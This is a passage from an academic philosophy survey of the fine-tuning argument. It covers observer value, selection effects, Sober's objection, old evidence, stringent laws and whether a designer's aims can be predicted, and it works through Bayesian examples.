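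If the constants are like the lottery, other values would have produced something just as special in its own way, and we have nothing to explain, whereas if they are like the straws, almost all other values would have produced nothing comparable. To decide which comparison is right, we need to know how observers differ from painite, clouds of hydrogen and whatever else a universe might contain.

### The value of observers

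Fumagalli, following the philosophers John Roberts and Roger White, suggests that a universe with intelligent life is valuable in a way that many universes are not. He points to abilities such as investigating the universe, choosing between right and wrong, and wondering what one's life means. Martians or very clever dolphins could have these abilities too, so the list is not specific to humans. Colyvan and colleagues object that defenders of the argument simply assume that intelligent life is valuable. Fumagalli accepts that anyone who relies on this assumption should state it as a premise.

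Most people would grant that the existence of observers is valuable, but it is less clear why that value should count against chance. If somebody rigged the straws, they presumably did it to save your life. A valuable result suggests interference only if something might have produced it because it is valuable. For the constants, that could be a designer or goodness itself. Parfit discusses a view, which he traces to Plato, that the universe exists because its existence is good. An unknown physical law with no tendency to favor value would be no more likely to produce valuable things than worthless ones.

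You can be persuaded by the value of observers without already believing in design, just as you can think it unlikely that a draw is rigged and change your mind when you see the result. But you have to consider it a serious possibility that something aimed at value, because a rival explanation with a low enough prior probability will remain less probable than chance even given the evidence.

Landsman objects that if life is special enough to suggest a designer, fine-tuning adds nothing, because people who find life that special would credit God with it even if all possible constants permitted it. Perhaps they would, but the constants would then give them no evidence, since chance would be certain to produce life-permitting ones. The argument for design needs life to be valuable, so that a designer might choose constants that permit it, and the range of such constants to be narrow, so that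 chance would probably not produce them.

The value of observers does not support the multiverse hypothesis. A process that gave universes random constants would be as likely to produce worthless universes as valuable ones. Observers would find themselves in universes that permit observers even if they had no value, and a universe of magnificent crystals would still have nobody to see it. Fumagalli takes no position on whether value supports the multiverse, but argues that if it supports any alternative to chance, it supports the whole group of alternatives over chance. But that support comes entirely from the hypotheses in which something aims at value, so it gives no reason to believe the others.

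### Complexity

Parfit responds to the charge that we exaggerate our own importance by arguing that life is special "if only because of its complexity". He writes that an earthworm's brain is more complicated than a lifeless galaxy. By this standard, even Earman's worms would be justified in marveling at the constants that make them possible. People can also agree that brains are complex without agreeing about what is valuable or whether there is a God.

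It is hard to say what kind of complexity matters. One standard measure, which Baras mentions in the draft paper *Calling for Explanation*, is the length of the shortest instructions that would reproduce a thing. A computer can produce a long string of alternating 3s and 5s from a short command, but it can reproduce a random string only if it is given the whole string. By this measure, a jumble of coin tosses is more complex than a hundred heads, although only the hundred heads make us suspicious. A full list of atomic positions would also be far longer for a lifeless galaxy than for a worm's brain. Parfit presumably means organised complexity, in which many parts work together, but there is no agreed measure of that.

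Even with such a measure, complexity would count against chance only if some rival hypothesis made it more probable than chance does. A designer might want complex things even without any interest in observers. Complexity would support the multiverse hypothesis only if observers need it.

Parfit also argues that the universe's initial conditions are special even apart from life, because under most others it would have collapsed almost at once or expanded too fast for even stars or heavy elements to form. This reply avoids the charge of self-importance, but it puts painite in the same class as people, since both need heavy elements. On this view, the fact that needs explaining is that the universe has any varied structure, and observers are only one example of it.

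### Hypotheses that predict observers

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Leslie thinks we should not dismiss fine-tuning as chance because design and the multiverse are reasonable explanations for it. Nobody has a comparable explanation for painite.

However, it is easy to invent a cosmic gem collector who set the constants to produce painite. This hypothesis would make painite just as probable as a designer who wanted observers would make observers. Defenders of design therefore have to argue that an agent who could set the constants would be more likely to care about other minds than about one mineral. That seems plausible, though humans are the only agents we can judge by. Even if it is true, it doesn't settle how strongly design predicts observers.

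An argument for God by Roger White, which Baras quotes in *Introducing an idea*, shows why it matters where the need for explanation comes from. White's premises are that a life-friendly universe needs explaining, that God's adjusting the constants would explain it satisfactorily, and that no available alternative is as good. If the only reason to think that a life-friendly universe needs explaining is that God would explain it, the first premise adds nothing to the second, and anyone who doubts that God is a good explanation can doubt both.

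Supporters of many universes can single out observers without assuming that anything prefers them. Astronomers could live in a universe without painite, but not in one without observers. So if there are many universes with varying constants, anyone who looks around will find constants that permit observers, but may not find constants that permit painite. An atheist can accept this reason for treating observers differently, and it does not depend on their value or complexity. But it also leads to an objection to the fine-tuning argument, because even if there is only one universe, its observers could not have found it lifeless.

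### Juhl's argument from causal ramification

In 2006 the philosopher Cory Juhl argued that we should expect life to depend sensitively on the constants. He calls a thing causally ramified if its existence depends causally on "a large and diverse collection of logically independent facts". This is true of almost everything above microscopic size. A pebble in a back yard could not exist without stars to make its elements, a planet to form its rock, and wind or water to wear it smooth. Each of these conditions depends on several constants, so many different changes to the constants could prevent the pebble from existing. Life depends on even more conditions. Juhl concludes that life's sensitivity to the constants is unsurprising and does not require "exotic explanations involving super-Beings or super-universes".

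Conditions that are each easy to meet can be very restrictive together. Suppose that each condition holds in nine tenths of parameter space, independently of the others. Something that needs ten such conditions is then possible in about 35 per cent of the space, something that needs a hundred in about one part in 38,000, and something that needs 700 in about one part in 10³².

According to *The Beginning and the End*, the physicist Rick Bradford reached a similar conclusion in 2011 from toy models and an argument about entropy. He argued that in any complex universe, the part of parameter space compatible with complexity must be small in some sense. He called this both "parameter sensitivity" and "fine tuning", but *The Beginning and the End* distinguishes the two and holds that his argument concerns only sensitivity.

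Even if the life-permitting region is bound to be small, that does not make the actual constants likely to fall inside it. A lock with a twelve-digit code opens for only one code in a trillion. It is no surprise that the lock depends on every digit, but it would be very surprising if a burglar guessed the code at the first attempt. Similarly, Juhl's argument explains why life is sensitive to the constants, but not why the constants permit life. The Stanford Encyclopedia explains that Juhl takes it as known that life exists and is causally ramified, and then finds its sensitivity unsurprising. Leslie and others set aside the knowledge that life exists and ask whether we should have expected life-friendly constants. Juhl can therefore be right about the sensitivity without refuting Leslie.

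His argument is more damaging if the sensitivity itself is the evidence. Roberts proposes this in *Fine-tuning and the infrared bull's-eye* (2012), which treats life's existence as background knowledge and its need for fine-tuning as the evidence. Fumagalli also takes the narrowness of the range as the important discovery. But if we already know that life exists, and anything like life is bound to be sensitive to the constants, we should expect to discover this sensitivity whether or not chance set them, so the discovery favours neither side. Fumagalli concedes that someone who takes for granted that life exists and is causally ramified may reasonably find its sensitivity unsurprising, but adds that the precision of the match may still be very surprising. This reply is reasonable only if we had some idea beforehand of how precise the match would be. Without knowing how many conditions life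 has to meet, we cannot say whether to expect a share of one in 38,000 or one in 10³².

Defenders can avoid this problem by using the existence of observers as the evidence and the narrow range as background. But then Juhl's pebble objection applies. If we set aside what we know to exist, the existence of a pebble is also very improbable, yet nobody bases a fine-tuning argument on it.

Fumagalli first replies with the example of a monkey that types the opening canto of Dante's *Inferno*. On a keyboard with 26 letters, there are about 10⁷¹⁰³ equally improbable sequences as long as the canto. Human interference would make Dante's text much more probable than chance would, but it would not do the same for most meaningless sequences. Fumagalli's second reply is that intelligent life has value, which would explain why people base such arguments on life and not on pebbles.

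The example of a monkey typing Dante's poem illustrates what would make life different from a pebble, but it does not show that life has this feature. The poem existed before the monkey touched the keyboard, and so did people who might want a monkey to type it. But the only beings we know of that care about observers are observers themselves, and they exist only because the constants permit them. The cases would be alike only if there were a real possibility that something favoured observers before any existed.

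Another, simpler answer to the pebble is that pebbles, like people, need heavy elements and planets, so a designer who wanted beings like us would probably also produce pebbles. One could base an argument for design on a pebble, but the reason to expect pebbles would be that the designer wanted observers.

### Accepting the constants as a brute fact

Someone can also agree that life-permitting constants are improbable but accept them without an explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia attributes this attitude to the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould and the philosophers Erik Carlson and Erik Olsson. They view fine-tuning like a particular sequence of coin tosses, which is improbable but needs no special explanation. Craig Callender asks whether every model of the universe will be deficient "until physics answers why there is something rather than nothing".

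Baras's draft lists Gould and Callender among writers who seem to hold a more general view, that we can never tell whether a fact has an explanation just by considering it, and must investigate to find out. The opposite extreme is the principle of sufficient reason, that every fact has an explanation. People who rely on this principle to reject brute constants must also explain why there is a God or a multiverse, and then explain that explanation.

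Landsman defends acceptance differently, writing that "life has been fine-tuned to our Universe", rather than the universe for life. He compares people who want an explanation to historians who write about the past as if it had been leading up to the present. He is right that organisms evolved to suit the conditions they found. But natural selection needs suitable constants before it can begin, so adaptation does not explain why our universe has them. Landsman thinks we should take that as given, so his position still depends on accepting a brute fact.

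The best case for accepting the constants as brute facts is that explanations have to stop somewhere, and the proposed ones assume a lot. Parfit notes that some theists regard God's existence as a brute fact. A multiverse has a similar problem if, as Baras argues in a draft, the mechanism that produces it is just as extraordinary as fine-tuning. A defender of brute facts can say that these explanations replace one unexplained fact with another and add something vast that nobody has observed. The philosopher John Worrall goes further and accuses people who refuse to accept a brute fact of resorting to a "pseudo-explanation" that nobody can test. Fumagalli answers that we may lack evidence for the alternatives because our instruments and minds are limited, not because the alternatives are false. That is possible, but it doesn't make any of them more probable.

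Landsman uses a short proof to argue that the cost of design is too high. Let *D* be the design hypothesis and *L* the existence of life. If a designer would be at least as likely to produce life as not, then

Pr(*D*) = Pr(*D* and *L*) + Pr(*D* and not *L*) ≤ 2 Pr(*D* and *L*) ≤ 2 Pr(*L*).

So if life has a negligible prior probability, design does too. The proof is valid, but the fine-tuning argument requires only that life be improbable given chance, not that it be improbable overall. If design had a prior probability of 1 in 100 and made life 50% likely, the overall probability of life would be at least 1 in 200, however improbable life was given chance. Critics who think design is less probable than that need a reason other than this proof.

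Parfit argues that even atheists should think God a more likely explanation than coincidence. He assumes that fewer than one in a billion billion of the possible initial conditions would have allowed life, and says the probability that God exists cannot be that low. But he admits that the calculation treats all the possible initial conditions as equally likely, and a different distribution could make coincidence much less improbable.

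### What physicists and philosophers think

*Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 1,675 people to a questionnaire that *Physics Magazine* posted online from 28 July to 9 September 2025. One question was what explains the values of the constants and the apparent coincidence that they permit life.

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| They are brute facts that need no further explanation | 26.0% |
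| A multiverse | 19.9% |
| A principle | 15.7% |
| A designer | 8.9% |
| A Darwinian process | 6.2% |
| Other answers or no opinion | 23.3% |

The brute-fact answer was the most common, but about half of the respondents chose one of the four explanations. Afshordi and colleagues emphasise that design and the multiverse together received only 28.8 per cent, although popular discussions often present them as the only choices.

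The respondents were readers of the magazine and members of the American Physical Society who chose to take part, not a random sample of physicists. Afshordi and colleagues therefore describe the results as a snapshot, not a precise estimate of what physicists believe. The question also combined two issues, since someone who chose "a principle" might expect a theory to fix the electron's mass without thinking that the existence of observers needs explaining.

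In an earlier survey of 85 scientists at a 2024 conference in Copenhagen, 33 per cent chose the brute-fact answer. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the difference from 26 per cent means little. In the PhilPapers survey of philosophers, 32 per cent favoured a brute fact, again the most common answer. Philosophers therefore seem at least as willing as physicists to leave the constants unexplained.

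Many of the physics respondents who wrote their own answers shared Earman's suspicion of the mud worms. One called it "unforgivably anthropocentric" to disagree.

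## Whether it matters that we could not have observed a lifeless universe

If the constants had ruled out observers, no one would have existed to discover this. Some critics conclude that life-permitting constants are no evidence against chance, since we were bound to find them however the constants got their values. Defenders of the fine-tuning argument reply that although any observer must find a universe that permits life, observers did not have to exist.

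### How a fishing net can mislead

In 1939 the astronomer Arthur Eddington imagined someone who casts a net into the ocean, catches nothing less than two inches long and concludes that no sea creature is smaller. But if anything shorter would have slipped through the net, the catch is no evidence about smaller creatures. When the way we gather evidence affects what we can infer from it, philosophers call this a selection effect. An observation selection effect occurs when the conditions an observer needs in order to exist limit what we can observe.

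In *Selection Biases in Likelihood Arguments*, Kotzen (2012) uses a version of the net example in which every throw brings up exactly one fish. Suppose that large fish make up either 90 per cent of the pond or 10 per cent. With an ordinary net, catching a large fish is nine times as probable in the first case as in the second. With a net that holds only large fish, catching one is certain in both cases, so the catch favours neither. Someone who ignored the size of the holes would violate the requirement of total evidence, which is that we reason from everything we know. Kotzen illustrates this requirement with a snake sliding towards you, which is a reason for alarm unless you also know that it is a harmless corn snake.

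Selection effects can also create evidence. *Four Problems about Self-Locating Belief* (Bradley 2012) describes an urn that someone fills after tossing a coin. If the coin lands tails, the urn gets one large ball and one small one. If it lands heads, the urn gets a single ball, and a second toss decides its size. A small ball then comes out. If it was drawn at random, this result had a probability of one half on either heads or tails, so it is no evidence about the coin. But suppose the ball fell through a hole too small for large balls. A small ball was then certain to come out on tails but had a probability of one half on heads, so the result favours tails, and therefore two balls, by 2 to 1. Bradley uses this case as a model for inferring many universes from fine-tuning.

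### Carter's principles and Dicke's explanation

Brandon Carter meant his anthropic principles as warnings about selection effects. His weak principle is that we can only find ourselves at a place and time where observers can exist, so our location is "necessarily privileged" in that respect. Most of the universe is almost empty, but we should not be surprised to find ourselves on a planet, since we could not have found ourselves in empty space.

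The strong principle applies the same idea to the universe as a whole, including its constants. Carter wrote that the universe "must be such as to admit within it the creation of observers". In their influential 1986 book, John Barrow and Frank Tipler took this to mean that the universe has to produce observers, as if that were its purpose. But Carter's "must" expresses an inference, as in "the streets are wet, so it must have rained". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carter himself pointed out that both principles describe the same bias, and the strong one goes further than the weak one only when combined with a multiverse hypothesis.

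Robert Dicke's reply to Paul Dirac shows what a selection effect can explain. The electric attraction between an electron and a proton is roughly 10⁴⁰ times as strong as their gravitational attraction. The age of the universe is also roughly 10⁴⁰ in the natural time units of atomic physics. Dirac suspected that a law keeps the two numbers roughly equal, which would require gravity to weaken as the universe ages.

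Dicke explained the match without assuming that gravity changes. Observers need heavy elements, many of which come from exploded stars, and they need a star that is still shining. How long stars shine depends on the strength of gravity relative to electromagnetism, and in atomic units their lifetimes are roughly the same enormous number. Observers therefore live when the age of the universe is close to that number, not at the much earlier or later times when the numbers would not match.

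Earman disputes that Dicke's argument counts as an explanation, but it does remove the need for Dirac's law. The argument works because ordinary cosmology already includes all the other periods in the universe's history. Dicke took the existence of observers for granted and asked only in which period they would find themselves. The chance hypothesis about the constants, however, describes only one universe with one set of values. A selection effect can then explain why any observers who exist see suitable constants, but not why there are observers.

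### Sober's objection

Elliott Sober argues that a selection effect nevertheless defeats the argument from fine-tuning to design. Let *R* be the fact that the constants are right for life, *D* the design hypothesis and *C* the chance hypothesis. The argument says that Pr(*R* | *D*) is much greater than Pr(*R* | *C*). Sober objects that this comparison leaves out how we obtained the evidence, just as the fisherman might leave out the holes in the net. In words that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Sober describes the missing information as "We exist, and if we exist, the constants must be right". Write *I* for the fact that we exist and add it to the background:

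Pr(*R* | *D* and *I*) = Pr(*R* | *C* and *I*) = 1.

The likelihoods are equal, so Bayes's rule leaves the odds unchanged, however wide or narrow the life-permitting region is. If the objection succeeds, life-permitting constants cannot be evidence for design, or any other hypothesis, over chance.

### The firing squad

The equation is correct, but a story of Leslie's suggests that it applies to the wrong question. A prisoner faces a firing squad, hears all the marksmen fire, and finds he is still alive. Suppose the chance that they would all miss by accident was one in a million, and the prisoner had thought beforehand that there was a one-in-a-thousand chance of a plot to spare him. The odds in favour of a plot are now about 1,000 to 1.

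On Sober's method, the prisoner must treat his survival as background information. His survival then has a probability of 1 whether or not there was a plot, so he should go on thinking that a plot is very unlikely. Kotzen adds that a bystander who saw the same events could suspect a plot, since nothing guaranteed that the bystander would see the prisoner alive. It is hard to believe that two people with the same information ought to reach opposite conclusions.

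Sober's answer depends on a difference in timing. The prisoner was alive before the shots, so he can start from that fact and ask how probable it was that he would still be alive afterwards. We have no such starting point, because nobody existed before the constants had their values. In a 2009 article, Sober allows that design might do better than an altered chance hypothesis that lets the constants switch between suitable and unsuitable values from one moment to the next. But the fine-tuning argument concerns constants that never change.

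Kotzen gives an example in which there is no observer at the start. Doctors put the egg you grew from in a dish shortly after it was fertilised. You do not know whether they stored it carefully or threw it around the laboratory. Kotzen thinks that your existence is evidence that they were careful, even though you could not have observed your own non-existence.

Counting cases supports this. Suppose that careful doctors handled 1,000 eggs, all of which became people, and careless doctors handled another 1,000, of which only ten did. About 99 per cent of the 1,010 people then owe their existence to careful doctors. If each of them did not count their own existence as evidence, and so put the probability that their doctor was careful at one half, their estimates would be far too low as a group. We have no such statistics for universes, but the example is a counterexample to the general claim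 that people cannot treat a fact as evidence if they could not have observed its absence.

### What belongs in the background

Jonathan Weisberg argued in *Firing squads and fine-tuning* (2005) that Sober treats the wrong information as background. For Weisberg, the selection effect consists only of the conditional statement "if we exist, the constants permit life". This statement leaves open whether we exist and is true on both design and chance, so adding it to the background changes neither likelihood. If life-permitting constants had a probability of 0.1 on design and one in a million on chance, those probabilities would stay the same.

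The conditional also gives the right answer for the fishing net. "If I catch a fish, it will be large" makes the catch worthless as evidence only because Kotzen's net was certain to bring up a fish. Suppose instead that each throw lands on one fish at random, and that a small fish slips through and leaves the net empty. The probability of finding a large fish in the net is then 0.9 if most of the fish are large and 0.1 if most are small. A large fish is therefore good evidence that most are large, even though the net could never have held a small one. The constants resemble this second net because, on the chance hypothesis, observers were not guaranteed.

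Kotzen thinks that the whole dispute over what to put in the background is misguided. If the size of the holes belongs there because it is a fact about how we got the evidence, it is unclear why the fact that the net came up with a large fish does not. But with that included, no catch could be evidence for anything. Kotzen proposes treating information about the process as further evidence. For a hypothesis *H*, evidence *E* and information *I* about how we obtained it, the quantity to compare is

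Pr(*E* and *I* | *H*) = Pr(*I* | *H*) × Pr(*E* | *H* and *I*).

Sober compares only the last factor. This is enough when *I* is equally probable on both hypotheses, as it is when you pick up a net without knowing what is in the pond. But suppose a research assistant knows what is in the pond and wants you to catch a typical fish, so he brings the net with large holes only if most of the fish are large. You were certain to catch a large fish with that net, but you can already infer from the assistant's choice that most of the fish in the pond are large.

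The table applies the formula to four cases. The figures for the prisoner and the constants are invented.

| Case | Hypotheses | Probability of *I* on each | Probability of *E* on each, given *I* | What *E* and *I* together favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A net with large holes, picked up in ignorance | Mostly large fish, mostly small fish | Equal | 1 and 1 | Neither |
| The assistant's net with large holes | Mostly large fish, mostly small fish | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | Mostly large fish, conclusively |
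| The prisoner is alive to observe | A plot to miss, an accident | 1 and 1 in a million | 1 and 1 | A plot, by a million to 1 |
| We exist to observe the constants | Design, chance | 0.1 and 1 in a million | 1 and 1 | Design, by 100,000 to 1 |

Sober's equality holds in every row, so it cannot explain why the first catch is worthless as evidence. Kotzen grants that once we take our existence into account, the life-permitting constants add no further evidence. But the existence of observers is itself evidence, and it does not matter whether we count that fact or the constants as the evidence.

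This answers the objection convincingly, provided that our existence has a meaningful probability on the chance hypothesis. Kotzen takes likelihoods to be objective. If Mary has won the lottery three times in a row, we can still say how improbable that was in a fair lottery, even though we know it happened. Unlike lotteries, the constants have no known chances, so most defenders of the fine-tuning argument rely on epistemic probability. They then have to say what degree of confidence in our existence would be reasonable, even though nobody has ever doubted that we exist.

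### Evidence that we have always had

Everyone knew that the universe permits life long before anyone measured a constant. On the standard Bayesian account, evidence changes our confidence in a hypothesis when we learn it. If we are already certain of *E*, then Pr(*E*) and Pr(*E* | *H*) are both 1, and Bayes's rule gives

Pr(*H* | *E*) = Pr(*H*) × 1 / 1 = Pr(*H*).

The philosopher Clark Glymour drew attention to this problem of old evidence in 1980. It also arises outside fine-tuning. Einstein's theory of gravity, for example, gained much of its early support by explaining an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than fifty years.

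One solution, defended by Colin Howson, is to ask what it would be reasonable to believe if we knew everything we now know except *E*. Robin Collins, who supports the argument for design, and Bradley Monton, who criticises it, both apply this to fine-tuning by imagining a reasoner who does not know that the constants permit life. They ask how learning this should change the reasoner's confidence. Sober's objection does not arise, because our existence is new evidence for this reasoner.

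Setting aside the knowledge that we exist is much harder than setting aside what we know about Mercury, because little else that we believe depends on Mercury. Monton points out that the reasoner would have to be unaware of existing, or at least of being alive. The reasoner also cannot know anything that implies life exists, which excludes every memory and every report of an experiment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Monton notes that the reasoner could not even use "Biblical accounts about Jesus" to judge how probable it is that God exists.

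A few things could still support a prior for design. Monton mentions arguments that use no observations, such as the ontological argument, which tries to derive God's existence from the concept of God. The reasoner could also use very general facts, such as the existence of a universe. Richard Swinburne holds that the God of traditional theism deserves a substantial prior because it is a simple hypothesis. Collins asks the reasoner to forget less, so if the argument concerns only one group of constants, the reasoner may know the laws, the initial conditions and the values of all the other constants.

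The fact that such a reasoner could not exist is a weak objection, because we use the story to ask how strongly some statements support others, and that doesn't require anyone to believe exactly those statements. The more serious worry is that so little information may not justify any particular prior, and the argument needs one that is not negligible.

### Counting life twice

Cory Juhl suspects that people who find design or many universes plausible at the outset are relying on evidence that already implies the constants permit life. If they then present life-permitting constants as new evidence, they use the same fact twice, which Juhl calls "double-dipping".

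Suppose that the odds of a rival hypothesis relative to chance should be 1 to 1,000,000 before we take life into account, and that the existence of life favours the rival by 10,000 to 1. The odds should then be 1 to 100. But someone might arrive at 1 to 100 by looking at the world, life included, and mistake this for a prior. If they then multiplied by 10,000, they would count the existence of life twice and wrongly get odds of 100 to 1 in favour of the rival.

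Fumagalli replies that defenders can avoid this by using separate evidence for the prior. For example, they could base it on one set of constants and apply the fine-tuning argument to another. They can also use evidence that implies life, as long as they count only what it adds. If *L* is the existence of life and *T* is some further fact, such as the existence of a religious text, then for a rival *A*

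final odds = prior odds × [Pr(*L* | *A*) / Pr(*L* | *C*)] × [Pr(*T* | *A* and *L*) / Pr(*T* | *C* and *L*)].

The last ratio measures how much more probable the text is on the rival hypothesis, given that there are living beings who could write one. Monton's restriction therefore applies to the prior odds but not the final odds. But Juhl's challenge still applies to anyone whose only reason for taking the rival hypothesis seriously comes from facts about a world with life in it.

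### The discovery that the laws are stringent

Roberts and White take the existence of life for granted. Their evidence is the discovery that the laws are stringent, meaning that they permit observers only for a narrow range of constants, rather than lax, meaning that they permit observers for a wide range. In *What fine-tuning's got to do with it* (2011), White argues that this discovery supports design even for someone who already knows that life exists. Observers can exist under lax laws too, so no selection effect guaranteed that we would find stringent ones. Fumagalli quotes Sober as accepting in 2019 that selection effects do not undermine this observation.

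In a simple model of the argument, design and no design are equally probable at the start, and stringent and lax laws are equally probable whether or not there is a designer. Life is certain if there is a designer. Without one, its probability is 0.01 under stringent laws and 0.5 under lax laws. We can picture this as 400 equally probable possibilities, 100 for each combination of design or no design with stringent or lax laws.

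| | Possibilities with life under stringent laws | Possibilities with life under lax laws |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| No design | 1 of 100 | 50 of 100 |

Knowing that there is life leaves 251 possibilities, of which 200 involve design, so the probability of design is about 0.80. Learning that the laws are stringent leaves only the 101 in the first column, of which 100 involve design, so the probability rises to about 0.99. If physicists had found that the laws were lax, the probability would have fallen to 100 in 150, or about 0.67. Without a designer, life nearly always arises under lax laws, so finding that the laws are stringent is evidence for design.

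This version only partly escapes Monton's worries about a reasoner who does not know that there is life, although Fumagalli holds that it does escape them. The 1 and the 50 in the bottom row come from asking how probable life was without a designer, before taking its existence into account. Critics who refuse to ask that question could start from the fact that life exists and give all four combinations the same probability. Learning that the laws are stringent would then leave the probability of design at one half. The discovery is new evidence, but to work out how strong it is, we still have to treat life as something that might not have existed.

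### A designer with no preference among life-permitting universes

Weisberg rejects the argument for a different reason. In 2010 he claimed that once we know that life exists, learning how finely tuned the constants have to be gives us no further evidence about design. White's reply assumes that stringent laws, considered apart from the existence of life, are no evidence against a designer. The table reflects this assumption by including equal numbers of designed possibilities under stringent and lax laws. In 2012 Weisberg objected that people who believe in design cannot justify this assumption. If all we know about the designer is that it wants life, we should think it equally likely to choose any of the set-ups that permit life, and nearly all of those have lax laws.

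In the model, life-permitting set-ups make up 0.01 of those with stringent laws and 0.5 of those with lax laws. A designer who chooses evenly among them picks stringent laws with a probability of

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.5) = 0.01 / 0.51 ≈ 0.02.

Of the 200 designed possibilities, about 4 now have stringent laws and 196 have lax laws. Without a designer, there is still 1 possibility with stringent laws that contains life, and 50 with lax laws. Under either kind of law, the designed possibilities outnumber the undesigned ones that contain life by about 4 to 1. The probability of design is therefore 0.80 both before and after physicists learn that the laws are stringent.

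Fine-tuning still affects how strongly life supports design, as Darren Bradley argues in *Weisberg on design* (2012). Suppose that, in Weisberg's version of the model, someone learned about the laws before learning that life exists. Stringent laws would lower the probability of design from 0.5 to about 0.04, because the model's designer rarely chooses them. Learning that life exists would then multiply the odds of design by 100, raising the probability to 0.80. Under lax laws, it would only double the odds. Bradley can therefore be right that life is much stronger evidence for design if the laws are stringent, even if Weisberg is right that stringent laws and life together make design no more probable than life alone does.

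Their disagreement with White depends on how a designer would choose the laws. In *Splitting the (In)Difference*, Dorst and Dorst defend White's assumption with the example of a novelist who wants the hero to overcome a challenge. We should not expect the challenge to be easy, because the novelist can make the hero succeed however hard it is. Similarly, a designer could choose the laws for other reasons and then adjust the constants until they permitted life.

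Dorst and Dorst think that we should be unsure which assumption is right, and that this uncertainty is enough for the argument to succeed. Suppose that we give White's assumption a probability of only one in ten and Weisberg's nine in ten. The probability of stringent laws, given a designer, is then

0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.02 ≈ 0.07.

That is more than three times the probability of stringent laws given life without a designer, which is 1 in 51. Discovering that the laws are stringent now raises the probability of design from 0.80 to about 0.93.

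With realistic figures, the effect is far greater. Dorst and Dorst use Collins's estimate that about one in 10⁵³ settings of the parameters would permit life. In their model, the discovery then supports design if White's assumption has a probability of more than 2 in 10⁵³, which is about the chance of tossing 175 heads in a row. Weisberg's result is also fragile, because it requires a designer's choices among life-permitting universes to match the pattern of chance exactly. Even a small departure would make stringent laws evidence for or against design.

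The plausibility of White's assumption depends partly on what laws are. Dorst and Dorst (2020) suggest in an earlier draft, *Fine-Tuning Divine Indifference*, that it fits the view that laws govern events, because a designer could then settle the laws first and fill in the details later. It fits less well with the view, common among followers of Hume, that laws only summarise what happens, because a designer could not then fix the laws before deciding what the rest of the universe would be like. A God who intervenes to make sure life appears would also have less reason to avoid stringent laws than one who starts the universe and leaves it alone.

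A tiny probability can also make a large difference for other hypotheses. Dorst and Dorst assume that without a designer, blind chance determines whether there is life. But "no design" also includes the possibility that something else, such as an unknown principle that favours life, would have produced life even under stringent laws. If that possibility has a probability of even one in a billion, stringent laws are vastly more probable without a designer than they would be by blind chance alone. The discovery of stringent laws then still counts heavily against chance, but whether it favours design over no design depends on whether White's assumption about a designer is more credible than the alternatives to a designer.

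## Design as an explanation

That observers could only have found life-permitting constants does not stop those constants from being evidence against chance. They are evidence for a designer only if a designer was more likely to produce them than chance was. Let *D* be the design hypothesis, that an agent set the laws or constants with some aim. Let *C* be the chance hypothesis and *L* the fact that the constants permit observers. The argument for design needs

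Pr(*L* | *D*) > Pr(*L* | *C*).

Physics bears mainly on the right-hand side. The argument's weak point is the left-hand side, the probability that a designer would choose constants that permit observers. Calculations about stars or nuclei don't help estimate it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces doubts about this probability back to John Venn in 1866 and John Maynard Keynes in 1921.

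### What a good God would want

Richard Swinburne starts from the God of traditional theism, who is eternal, all-powerful, all-knowing, perfectly free and perfectly good. A good being has reason to make other good things, and Swinburne thinks these include embodied agents who can choose between good and bad and affect one another. Such agents need a world orderly enough for them to learn what their actions will do. Swinburne concludes that we can be at least moderately confident that God, if he exists, would make an orderly world with a place for "humans", Swinburne's term for beings of this general kind, whatever their biology.

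Other defenders think a much lower Pr(*L* | *D*) would be enough. Michael Rota argues that the argument would still be strong if it were as low as one in a billion, and John Hawthorne and Yoaav Isaacs made a similar point in 2018. If a life-permitting Higgs value has a probability of 10⁻³³ on chance, as Barnes calculates, then even with Rota's figure it is 10²⁴ times as probable on design as on chance.

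Assuming that a designer has one chance in a billion of choosing a life-permitting Higgs value is modest only if the probability of such a value on chance is far lower. If we spread probability evenly over the logarithm of the Higgs value, starting at 1 GeV, the probability on chance is about 1 in 19. That is about 50 million times higher than the probability on design, so finding a life-permitting value would be strong evidence against design. Rota's version therefore depends as much as Swinburne's on how one spreads probability over the constants.

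### Can anyone predict a designer?

Sober objects that we learn what designers tend to do by watching humans, so the less a supposed designer resembles a human, "the more in the dark we are" about what would count as a sign of its work. Jan Narveson more bluntly calls bodiless creators of universes a category that is "way, way out of control".

Neil Manson defends this position in *How not to be generous to fine-tuning sceptics* (2018, in print 2020). The title refers to the one-in-a-billion figure, which its supporters present as a generous concession. Manson replies that sceptics want a reason to think that life-permitting constants are not extremely improbable on design too, rather than a different figure. The tiny probability on chance does not provide that reason. Any particular jumbled sequence of 400 coin tosses has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹²¹, but nobody concludes that God is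 more likely than that to have wanted that exact sequence. Manson adds that an all-powerful God would have countless other options, including minds without bodies and living things that survive by miracle under hostile laws.

Barnes suggests counting a designer's possible reasons. If there are *n* of them and one is to bring about life, the probability that the designer acts on it is about 1/*n*. Barnes sees no grounds for thinking that *n* is anywhere near 10¹³⁶, the figure he uses for the improbability of life by chance. But the list of possible aims has no obvious end. The philosopher Philip Goff points out that a different strong force might be "fine-tuned" for a universe with precisely 10⁸⁰ neutrons. A designer could also aim for one neutron more or one fewer.

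Rota replies that because embodied persons have value, a designer would be more likely to aim for life than for a certain number of neutrons. Someone who doubts that anything has objective value can still use this reasoning. If the probability that such value exists is one in a billion, and the probability that a designer would act on it is also one in a billion, their product is 10⁻¹⁸, far above 10⁻³³. A sceptic who refuses to assign even these probabilities is claiming that our ideas about value are no evidence of what an intelligent agent might do, which is a much stronger claim than that we cannot predict a designer with confidence.

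Barnes tests the stronger claim by imagining that physicists find the opening of the Gospel of John written inside every atom. If we knew nothing about what God might do, this would be no evidence for God, which is absurd. Boyce (2026) replies in *Sceptical theists can endorse the fine-tuning argument* that anyone who read this text would already know a great deal of history, including that many people believe it reveals God's intentions. The usual fine-tuning argument can't use any history, because it treats the existence of life as the evidence. Barnes's example refutes total scepticism about God's aims, but it doesn't show how probable life is if God exists.

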